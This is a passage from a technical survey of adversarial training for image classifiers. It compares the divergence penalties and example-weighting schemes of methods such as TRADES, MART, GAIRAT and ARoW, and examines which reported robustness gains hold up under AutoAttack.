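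Some unstable runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. To imitate this, Li and colleagues' algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever the measure exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous epoch. It never saves a network whose measure is above the threshold. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of stable runs. PGD accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, as expected, because it was no longer inflated. The check adds little computation because validation already runs the attack. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that smooths the loss with respect to the weights, did not eliminate the instability.

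## Does it matter how the difference between clean and attacked predictions is measured?

TRADES uses KL divergence to compare a network's predictions on a clean image and its attacked copy. Researchers have tried several other measures, some of them before TRADES. The choice matters fairly little. When an attack changes a prediction only slightly, most measures agree up to a constant factor, which the penalty's coefficient can absorb. They differ when the attack changes the prediction a lot, but in the experiments below, replacing only the KL divergence changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than two points.

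### The measures on two examples

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities on the clean and attacked images, $z$ and $z'$ the corresponding logits, and $m$ the average of $p$ and $q$. The table shows six measures for two examples, and the first class is correct in both. In the mild example, already used for TRADES, the attack moves the prediction from $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. In the severe example, it moves the prediction from $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ to $(0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$. The "push" is the size of the measure's gradient with respect to the attacked image's logit for the correct class, which shows how strongly a training step pushes that logit up.

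| Measure | Formula | Mild: value | Mild: push | Severe: value | Severe: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean to attacked | $\sum p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$ | 0.097 | 0.20 | 4.45 | 0.97 |
| KL, attacked to clean | $\sum q_k \log (q_k/p_k)$ | 0.109 | 0.22 | 4.45 | 0.09 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\frac12 \sum p_k \log (p_k/m_k) + \frac12 \sum q_k \log (q_k/m_k)$ | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Squared Fisher-Rao | $\left(2 \arccos \sum \sqrt{p_k q_k}\right)^2$ | 0.205 | 0.42 | 7.41 | 0.54 |
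| Squared distance, probabilities | $\sum (p_k - q_k)^2$ | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.88 | 0.04 |
| Squared distance, logits | $\sum (z_k - z'_k)^2$ | 0.59 | 0.67 | 42.0 | 9.17 |

The last row uses the log probabilities as logits. Adding a constant to every logit of one image would change this distance without changing either prediction.

In the mild example, four times the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.101 and half the squared Fisher-Rao distance is 0.103. Both lie between the two KL values. This is no coincidence. If $v_k = z'_k - z_k$ is the change in each logit and $\bar v = \sum p_k v_k$ is its average, then for small changes

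$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac12 \sum_k p_k (v_k - \bar v)^2$$

KL in the other direction has the same approximation, and so do the Jensen-Shannon and squared Fisher-Rao measures after rescaling. The two plain squared distances weight the classes differently. For example, squared distance between logits counts a change in a very unlikely class as much as an equal change in the most likely one.

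The measures give different gradients on the severe example. For KL from clean to attacked, the gradient on each attacked logit is $q_k - p_k$, which stays near its maximum size when the network is confidently wrong. For KL from attacked to clean, it is $q_k\left(\log(q_k/p_k) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$. The factor $q_k$ makes this small when the network gives the correct class almost no probability on the attacked image. Squared distance between probabilities has the same weakness, but the gradient of squared distance between logits, $2(z'_k - z_k)$, has no upper limit.

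### Virtual adversarial training

Penalising changes in the prediction predates TRADES by several years. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) used KL divergence to measure how much a small perturbation can change a model's output. Its penalty needs no labels. The perturbation is called "virtual" because the search for it uses the model's own prediction in place of the true label.

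TRADES starts its search with a little noise because the divergence is flat at the clean input. Virtual adversarial training makes use of that flatness. For a small perturbation $r$, the divergence is approximately $\frac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the clean input. Among all perturbations of a fixed L2 length, the one that maximises this expression points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds that direction without ever computing $H$:

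1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at $x + \xi d$, where $\xi$ is a very small number. Since the gradient is zero at $x$, the result is approximately $\xi H d$.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new $d$.
4. Repeat if needed, then set the perturbation to $\epsilon d$.

Each multiplication by $H$ stretches $d$ most along the leading eigenvector. If the two eigenvalues were 10 and 1 and $d$ started with equal components along both eigenvectors, one round would make the first component ten times the second. According to *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019), which reuses the procedure, one round is enough in practice. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) state in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that computing the penalty's gradient takes no more than two forward-backward passes, far fewer than a ten-step search needs.

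The saving depends on the quadratic approximation, which becomes less accurate as the budget grows. The method also has a different goal from TRADES. Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test data when labels are scarce, and they reported the best semi-supervised results of the time on CIFAR-10 and on photographed house numbers. Those results don't measure robustness to a strong attack, and the method predates AutoAttack.

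### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained on adversarial examples and added a penalty on the squared distance between the clean and attacked logits. They reported that accuracy under a white-box PGD attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

About four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the method from 27.9% to 0.6%. They used the threat model that Kannan and colleagues had specified, a white-box targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. The drop therefore came from a better search for adversarial inputs, not from giving the attacker more freedom.

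Kannan and colleagues' own results had included a warning sign. Pairing the logits of clean images only, with no adversarial examples in training, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this result surprising and says it led to an even simpler variant that just penalises large logits. It is hard to see why either penalty should remove adversarial examples, but both change the loss surface that an attack climbs. The likely explanation is in the title of a follow-up paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018).

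This doesn't prove that squared distance is a bad measure in general. Some TRADES runs also mask their gradients, and several later methods use squared error without a comparable drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. Since any penalty of this kind can encourage masking, a PGD result alone is weak evidence that these measures improve robustness.

### Fisher-Rao distance and true metrics

KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The KL divergence from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$ is 1.76, but the two steps through $(0.5, 0.5)$ add up to $0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88$.

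The Fisher-Rao distance is a true metric. It is the length of the shortest path between two distributions, with each small step measured by how easily one could detect the change in distribution from samples. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) derives the closed formula in the table for softmax outputs. Its method, FIRE, replaces KL with the squared distance in both the penalty and the search for the perturbation. In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, varying FIRE's coefficient produced all the best available trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, whereas TRADES missed a segment of them.

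On CIFAR-10, FIRE reached 51.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.47% for TRADES, with nearly equal clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.89% to 26.42%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points. Training took about 20% less time. These are averages over five runs, but two details weaken the case for the new measure. Another set of TRADES runs in the same paper reached 52.12% under AutoAttack, above FIRE, although with clean accuracy 1.2 points lower. FIRE also used a coefficient of 12, compared with 6 for TRADES. Since the squared Fisher-Rao distance is about twice the KL divergence for small changes, FIRE's penalty was roughly four times as strong for those changes, so the comparison changed the penalty's strength as well as its shape.

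SCORE (self-consistent robust error), which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a metric for a different reason. TRADES asks for the same prediction everywhere in the ball around an image. Pang and colleagues argue that this overcorrects, because the true label probabilities may themselves vary a little within the ball. With $\pi(x)$ for the true probabilities, $p(x)$ for the model's, and $d$ for a metric, the error they want to reduce is the largest value of $d(\pi(x'), p(x'))$ in the ball. Nobody knows $\pi(x')$ for a perturbed image, but the triangle inequality gives

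$$d(\pi(x'), p(x')) \le d(\pi(x'), \pi(x)) + d(\pi(x), p(x'))$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second compares the attacked prediction with the clean image's label, a comparison that can be made during training. This step isn't possible with KL divergence. Pang and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack, and the models ranked near the top of RobustBench at the time. But they also trained on a million generated images, so it's hard to tell from the ranking how much the metric itself contributed.

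### Jensen-Shannon consistency between attacked views

Which predictions a penalty compares can matter more than the measure. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, make two randomly altered versions of each training image, using AutoAugment, a strong mix of crops, flips, colour changes and erased patches. They attack each version separately and then penalise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two attacked predictions:

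$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{2} L_{\text{adv}}(T_i(x), y) + \lambda \, \text{JS}\big(\hat p(T_1(x) + \delta_1),\; \hat p(T_2(x) + \delta_2)\big)$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the random alterations, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and $\hat p$ is a softmax sharpened by dividing the logits by 0.5. The idea is that an attack usually pushes an image towards the class the network already finds most confusable with the right one, and this class should be the same for both altered versions of the image. A trained network put 77% of the attacked images it got wrong in that class.

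A small residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had 44.9% accuracy under a hundred-step PGD attack at the end of training. AutoAugment alone raised this to 55.2%, and the Jensen-Shannon penalty added only 1.2 points more. When Tack and colleagues applied the same divergence to the two clean versions instead, accuracy was 53.1%, lower than with AutoAugment alone, so the effect of the divergence depended on which predictions it compared.

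Tack and colleagues also measured accuracy under AutoAttack. For PGD training, accuracy at the end of training rose from 40.4% to 48.6%, but most of that gain came from preventing a late decline. At the best checkpoint of each run, accuracy rose only from 47.6% to 49.1%. For TRADES, accuracy at the best checkpoint fell slightly, from 49.3% to 49.0%. These figures include the effect of AutoAugment, which the baselines did not use.

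### Taking the KL loss apart

A more recent line of work keeps KL but changes the way it acts on the network. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) showed that KL produces the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, extend that work. Their argument starts from the gradients of $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ with respect to the two sets of logits:

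$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]$$

The gradient on the attacked logits is familiar. It is what cross-entropy gives when the clean probabilities $p$ serve as a soft label, a target that spreads its probability over several classes. The gradient on the clean logits compares gaps between pairs of classes. For each pair, it takes the gap between the two logits on the clean image, subtracts the same gap on the attacked image, and weights the result by $p_j p_k$. A squared error on those gaps has exactly this gradient. Adding the two pieces gives

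$$\frac14 \sum_{j,k} \bar w_{jk} \big[(z_j - z_k) - \overline{(z'_j - z'_k)}\big]^2 - \sum_j \bar p_j \log q_j, \qquad w_{jk} = p_j p_k$$

where a bar means that training treats the quantity as a constant.

The mild example confirms this. The gap between the first two logits shrinks by 1.03 from the clean to the attacked prediction, and the gap between the first and third shrinks by 0.34. The weights on these pairs are 0.14 and 0.07, so the gradient on the first clean logit is $0.14 \times 1.03 + 0.07 \times 0.34 \approx 0.17$. Differentiating KL directly gives the same number. The loss values differ (0.98 for the decoupled form and 0.097 for KL), but only the gradients affect training. The squared-error part equals 0.083, the same as the small-change approximation of KL, because the weighted sum over pairs is another way to write that variance.

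The decomposition shows that KL treats its two arguments differently. The cross-entropy moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one, and the squared error moves the clean prediction towards the attacked one. Cui and colleagues make three changes:

- **Shared gradient.** The squared error now moves both sets of logits.
- **Flatter weights.** They raise each weight to the power 0.4. In the mild example, the largest weight between two different classes falls from 7 times the smallest to about 2.2 times.
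- **Class averages.** They compute the weights from the average prediction for the image's true class. With the image's own prediction, a misclassified image puts the most weight on the wrong class.

They added the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights and gradually increases the budget:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
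|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, no changes | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With shared gradient | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| With flatter weights as well | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| With class averages as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The total gain is 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 2.9 of clean accuracy. Flatter weights account for most of the robust gain. The shared gradient added little, which makes sense because KL already sends gradients to both predictions in adversarial training. Some of the gain may come from tuning. AutoAttack accuracy ranged between 30.95% and 31.91% as the cross-entropy coefficient varied from 2 to 5, and the reported model uses the best value.

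In the cleanest test, Cui and colleagues trained on tens of millions of generated images, using an existing recipe and replacing only its KL loss. The improved loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a percentage point, from 38.83% to 39.37% on CIFAR-100 and from 67.31% to 67.75% on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results are for knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. They involve no attack. The small network's ordinary accuracy rose from 71.03% to 71.91%. The shared gradient mattered more here, accounting for 0.57 of the 0.88 points. In distillation the larger network is frozen, so ordinary KL loses its squared-error part completely.

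### Mixing KL with squared error

Two methods from 2025 combine or exchange these measures. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks side by side. A small guide network receives clean images, and a larger target network receives attacked versions and learns to match the guide's clean output. LBGAT, an earlier method with this design, used only squared error for the matching. D2R adds a KL term with a coefficient of 30 and uses both networks to generate the attack.

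D2R also has a term for clean images, the absolute difference between the KL divergences in the two directions. This choice is odd because the term can be zero even when the networks disagree completely. In the severe example above, the KL divergence is 4.45 in both directions, so the term is zero although one prediction is confidently right and the other confidently wrong. The other terms have to prevent such disagreement.

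*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) trains a single network using an attack that takes little compute. Its baseline, FGSM-PGK, penalises the squared distance between the predictions at the start and end of the attack. RegMix replaces this penalty with KL divergence in both directions, one weighted 2.5 times as heavily as the other on CIFAR-10, and adds another KL term that keeps the attacked prediction close to the clean one.

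Both papers ran AutoAttack. Each row compares the new method with its squared-error baseline:

| Method | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2R | CIFAR-10 | 88.22% → 85.68% | 52.23% → 54.65% |
| D2R | CIFAR-100 | 60.64% → 61.72% | 29.33% → 29.61% |
| RegMix | CIFAR-10 | 81.58% → 80.08% | 49.51% → 49.86% |
| RegMix | CIFAR-100 | 56.27% → 53.57% | 26.86% → 27.42% |

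D2R's gain of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 is the largest here, but its clean accuracy fell by about as much. In the same comparison, TRADES scored 53.40% with almost the same clean accuracy as D2R. D2R's advantage over TRADES is therefore 1.25 points, and it requires training a second network. About 0.6 points of D2R's gain came from the joint attack rather than the loss.

On CIFAR-10, RegMix raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points under ten-step PGD but only 0.35 under the stronger AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points while robustness rose by 0.56, a trade-off that a larger coefficient in TRADES can also produce.

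## Should hard and easy training examples count equally?

PGD training and TRADES give every training image the same weight and attack it with the same budget. But some images lie so close to the network's decision boundary that one small step changes the prediction, while others withstand the whole attack. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) groups several methods that use this difference. Some give the fragile images more weight, while others attack them more gently. In the only AutoAttack comparison below that covers most of these methods on one network, their CIFAR-10 results range from 1.2 points above PGD training to 7.6 points below it.

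### Why examples might need different treatment

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The network misclassified 13% of the training images even without an attack. They then retrained it several times, each time changing how they treated either these images or an equally large set of correctly classified ones.

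Leaving the misclassified images unattacked lowered robust accuracy sharply, while doing the same to the correctly classified images barely changed it. Replacing PGD with FGSM made almost no difference on the misclassified images but lowered robustness on the correctly classified ones. Adding a KL penalty like that of TRADES helped on both sets, and more on the misclassified one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue for weighting training examples unequally because a network's capacity is limited. Residual networks can fit the clean CIFAR-10 training set completely, but after 100 epochs of PGD training they still made errors on attacked training images. As training continued, more images withstood the attack, so the average loss came to include many safe images and few fragile ones.

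One objection is that cross-entropy already gives hard examples more weight, because its gradient is larger when the correct class has a low probability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reply that adversarial training weakens this effect. The network learns to prevent inputs from having a high loss, so the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images matter.

### MART

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training). PGD on cross-entropy finds the attacked image $\hat x$, and the network then minimises

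$$-\log p_y(\hat x) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat x)\Big) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The two logarithms make up the boosted cross-entropy. One is the ordinary loss of PGD training, and the other penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. The remaining term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct class on the clean example.

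This weight comes from comparing whether the attack changes the prediction with whether the attacked prediction is wrong. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, these conditions are equivalent, so a separate penalty on changes adds nothing. If it misclassifies the clean image, they differ, and Wang and colleagues add the penalty only in this case. A yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient, so they replace it with $1 - p_y(x)$.

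An image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8. The same divergence therefore counts 16 times as much for the second image. At $\lambda = 5$, the divergence is multiplied by 0.25 for the first image and by 4 for the second. In the earlier mild example, where the attack moves the prediction from $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, the boosted cross-entropy is $0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20$ and the weighted penalty is $5 \times 0.097 \times 0.3 \approx 0.15$.

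On WRN-34-10, MART's best checkpoint reached 58.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 56.4% for TRADES and 52.7% for PGD training. Under the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which maximises the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, the figures were 54.6%, 52.0% and 50.7%. Removing the weight, removing the KL term, or replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy each lowered robustness. Wang and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking when they tested with a gradient-free attack, but they did not run AutoAttack.

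### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, wanted to recover clean accuracy. They argue that the last steps of PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary and in among images of another class, where it is very hard to fit. In a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the hidden-layer outputs for attacked images from the two classes overlapped heavily after 20 PGD steps, but much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

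Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the attack $\tau$ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. With a maximum of ten steps and $\tau = 1$, an image first misclassified at the third step gets one more step, while an image that is never misclassified gets all ten. The images that are easiest to misclassify therefore get the weakest attacks. Attacks get longer as the network becomes more robust, so training moves from easier to harder inputs without a fixed schedule. Since many attacks end early, FAT needs fewer backward passes than PGD training.

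Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported 89.3% clean accuracy with a WRN-32-10, two points above the published figure for PGD training. Accuracy under PGD-20 was nearly the same, at 46.1% for their method and 45.8% for PGD training. When they raised the training budget to 16/255, clean accuracy fell to 87.0% and accuracy under PGD-20 rose to 49.9%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of FAT and PGD training on the same architecture. FAT's accuracy was only 0.7 points lower under PGD-20, but it was 5.2 points lower (46.1% compared with 51.3%) under a stronger attack with five restarts of forty steps each. At the last checkpoint, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points under the stronger attack.

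### A separate budget for each image

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), short for max-margin adversarial training, replaces the fixed budget with each image's margin, which is its distance to the decision boundary. The linear classifier in the first section had a score of 0.5 and absolute weights summing to 3, so the L-infinity margin is $0.5/3 \approx 0.167$. A budget of 0.1 is too small to reach the boundary, and a budget of 0.2 goes past it.

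Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the worst-case logit gap moves the decision boundary away from an image when the perturbation budget equals the image's distance to the boundary. A smaller budget raises only a lower bound on that distance, while a larger one raises an upper bound and may let the distance itself shrink. Training with a fixed budget can therefore fail to protect the images closest to the boundary.

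MMA training handles each image as follows.

1. If the network misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image.
2. Otherwise, run PGD with the budget stored for this image.
3. Search along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction flips, and store its distance as the new budget.
4. If that distance is below a threshold $d_{\max}$, train on cross-entropy at that point.

Ding and colleagues also add a clean loss for all images. Without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

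They report that MMA training achieves higher robust accuracy than PGD training when averaged over several attack sizes, and that it is less sensitive to $d_{\max}$ than PGD training is to its budget. MMA is therefore most useful when the attacker's budget is unknown. At the usual budget of 8/255, Wang and colleagues found little difference between the two. MMA reached 48.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 45.8% under C&W, compared with 47.6% and 46.0% for PGD training.

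Methods that use less computation to maximise the distance to the decision boundary can produce models that look much more robust than they are. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained VGG-16 networks with a loss that estimates the distance from a single gradient. The most robust version had 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone but 0.1% under the full ensemble. DyART, which searches for the boundary and computes more accurately how the distance depends on the weights, kept 33.2% under the full ensemble, with 72.8% clean accuracy. Using a better boundary search in the simple method did not help, so Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's weight gradient makes the difference. They did not train a VGG-16 with PGD, so the experiment doesn't show whether DyART improves on the standard method.

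### ARoW and helper examples

Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, keep the clean loss of TRADES and change the weight on its penalty. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), minimises

$$L_{\text{LS}}(x, y) + 2\lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(\hat x)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{LS}}$ is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The weight resembles MART's but uses the attacked image instead of the clean one.

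The difference is large when an attack turns a confident correct prediction into a confident error. In the severe example from the previous section, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.98 to 0.01. MART multiplies the divergence by 0.02, while ARoW multiplies it by 0.99. The image still adds to MART's loss through the boosted cross-entropy, which is about 8.5, but the KL term contributes almost nothing.

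ARoW's weight comes from an upper bound on robust error. Yang and colleagues show that this error is at most the natural error plus the probability that an attack both changes the prediction and leaves the correct class with a predicted probability below one half. They replace the indicator for the last condition with $2(1 - p_y(\hat x))$, which is never smaller than the indicator. As in TRADES, the practical loss uses KL divergence, so it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

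At $\lambda = 3$, the value used on CIFAR-10, ARoW's coefficient ranges from 0 to 6. It therefore never penalises an image more than TRADES does at $\beta = 6$, and it penalises robust images much less. This lighter penalty may explain why ARoW also has higher clean accuracy. Its gains in robustness came mainly from fragile images. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by how confidently a PGD-trained network classified them under attack. In the most fragile group, the ARoW-trained network resisted ten-step PGD on 357 images and the TRADES-trained network on 317. In the most robust group, the counts were nearly equal, at 3,529 and 3,524.

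Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, tries to stop the boundary from moving unnecessarily far from the training images. It adds a third term to TRADES, computed on a helper image twice as far from the clean image as the attacked one:

$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2(\hat x - x)$$

If the attack moves a pixel by 8 brightness levels, the helper moves it by 16. The helper's label is the class an ordinarily trained network predicts for the attacked image, which is often wrong. The network learns to keep its prediction stable within the budget but to let it change beyond that. The method requires training an ordinary network first.

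### Geometry-aware reweighting

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training), the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, weights each image by how quickly PGD fools the network. Let $\kappa$ be the number of steps, out of $K$, at which the network still classifies the image correctly. One version of the weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With a ten-step attack, the weight is almost 1 for an image the network misclassifies before the attack starts, 0.98 at $\kappa = 3$, 0.5 at $\kappa = 5$, 0.02 at $\kappa = 7$, and less than 0.0001 for an image it still classifies correctly after all ten steps. Training rescales the weights within each batch, then multiplies the cross-entropy on each attacked image by its weight. All images count equally during the early epochs, when the decision boundary is still unreliable.

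On WRN-32-10, GAIRAT's best checkpoint had 57.8% accuracy under PGD-20, 5.9 points above PGD training. It lost only 1.2 points of clean accuracy, and was still 4.3 points ahead when the attack used five restarts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) undid this gain by multiplying the logits by 10 inside the attack. GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 53.8% at the last checkpoint to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on a PGD-trained network, whose accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Running PGD for 200 finer steps had hardly affected GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of adding steps did not reveal the problem.

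Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradient masking caused by the reweighted loss. The gradient formula for cross-entropy suggests how this could work, because it weights each wrong class by its probability. With logits 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and the first class correct, the two wrong classes have almost equal weight, so the attack moves toward both at once. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives the nearer wrong class 2.7 times the weight of the other. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so any benefit would come from a better direction rather than a larger gradient.

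Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well and argue that training against one attack cannot be expected to stop all others. But the scaled attack stays within the same perturbation budget as PGD, so the PGD figure overstated GAIRAT's robustness.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, add that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images weights below 0.2, nearly discarding them. They also found that the images most vulnerable to PGD are often not those most vulnerable to C&W, so weighting images by one attack neglects some that are vulnerable to another.

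Their repair, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with one or more methods and gives each attacked copy its own weight $\omega_j$:

$$\Big[C - \sum_j \omega_j\Big]_+ L(x, y) + \sum_j \omega_j L(\hat x_j, y)$$

The bracket is set to zero if negative. With $C = 1$ and a single attack, an image whose attacked copy has a weight of 0.1 has a weight of 0.9 on its clean loss, so safe images always contribute to training.

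On ResNet-18, Gao and colleagues found:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 81.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.8% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 48.60% |

LRAT removes the damage done by GAIRAT, but under AutoAttack it beats PGD training by only 0.03 points, well within the variation between runs. On WRN-32-10, it scores 0.08 points below PGD training.

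### Which gains hold under AutoAttack

Yang and colleagues trained most of these methods on WRN-34-10, averaging the weights over training to limit robust overfitting. The figures are means of three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% | 28.66% |
| GAIRAT | 85.44% | 67.27% | 46.41% | 24.19% |
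| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% | 29.68% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% | 29.07% |
| HAT | 86.98% | 56.81% | 54.63% | 29.42% |
| ARoW | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% | 30.42% |

GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD-20 and the lowest under AutoAttack on both datasets. MART is 2.1 points behind PGD training on CIFAR-10 but one point ahead on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

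Much of MART's original lead had already disappeared under PGD-20, because the PGD-trained baseline was nearly five points stronger than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while MART scored about the same. Under AutoAttack, MART fell behind the baseline. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left MART with 56.3% accuracy, while its attack on logit differences left 51.9%. Yang and colleagues call this gradient masking. The masking is limited. The gradient-free Square Attack left 58.6%, so gradients still help an attacker, provided they come from a loss other than cross-entropy.

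On CIFAR-10, ARoW improves on TRADES by 0.84 points in robust accuracy and 1.8 points in clean accuracy. Part of the robust gain comes from label smoothing. The gap is 0.49 points when both methods use smoothing and 0.70 when neither does. HAT improves on TRADES by 0.32 points in robust accuracy and 1.1 points in clean accuracy. These improvements in the trade-off are small but real, although the comparison comes from the paper that introduced ARoW.

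Extra data narrows the differences further. On WRN-28-10 with 500,000 additional images, HAT reached 60.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and ARoW 60.91%, compared with 60.57% for a TRADES recipe with a newer activation function and weight averaging.

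## Does the training attack maximise the right quantity?

The methods in the last section change how much each image counts or how far the attack may go, but nearly all of them still find the attacked image by maximising cross-entropy or KL divergence. The defender wants fewer errors, and a perturbation can raise either quantity a lot without causing a misclassification.

### A higher loss without an error

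Suppose a network has three classes, the first of which is correct, and two perturbations fit within the budget. Perturbation A gives the probabilities $(0.36, 0.32, 0.32)$ and perturbation B gives $(0.45, 0.50, 0.05)$. Under A the loss is $-\log 0.36 = 1.02$ and the prediction is still correct. Under B the loss is 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. PGD searches for higher loss, so it favours A, and the network trains on an input it already classifies correctly.

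This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while whether the prediction is wrong also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. A prediction is certainly right if the correct class has more than half the probability, and certainly wrong if it has less than $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. If the loss is between $\log 2 = 0.69$ and $\log C$, the prediction can be right or wrong. The value of $\log C$ is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes the range is empty, and maximising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the margin.

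*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which maximising cross-entropy exactly still fails to find a misclassified input. A linear classifier has the logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, the clean input is $(0, -1)$, the first class is correct, and the L2 budget is 0.8. Within that budget, cross-entropy is highest at $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are $(0.2, 0, 0)$, the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is still correct. A diagonal move of the same length reaches $(0.57, -0.43)$, where the logits are $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$ and the classifier predicts the third class, although the loss is only 0.92. The change in $x_1$ raises the third logit but lowers the second, which partly offsets the increase in cross-entropy.

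Multiplying the logits by 10, as Hitaj and colleagues did in their attack on GAIRAT, would make the cross-entropy attack take the diagonal too.

### One objective for each player

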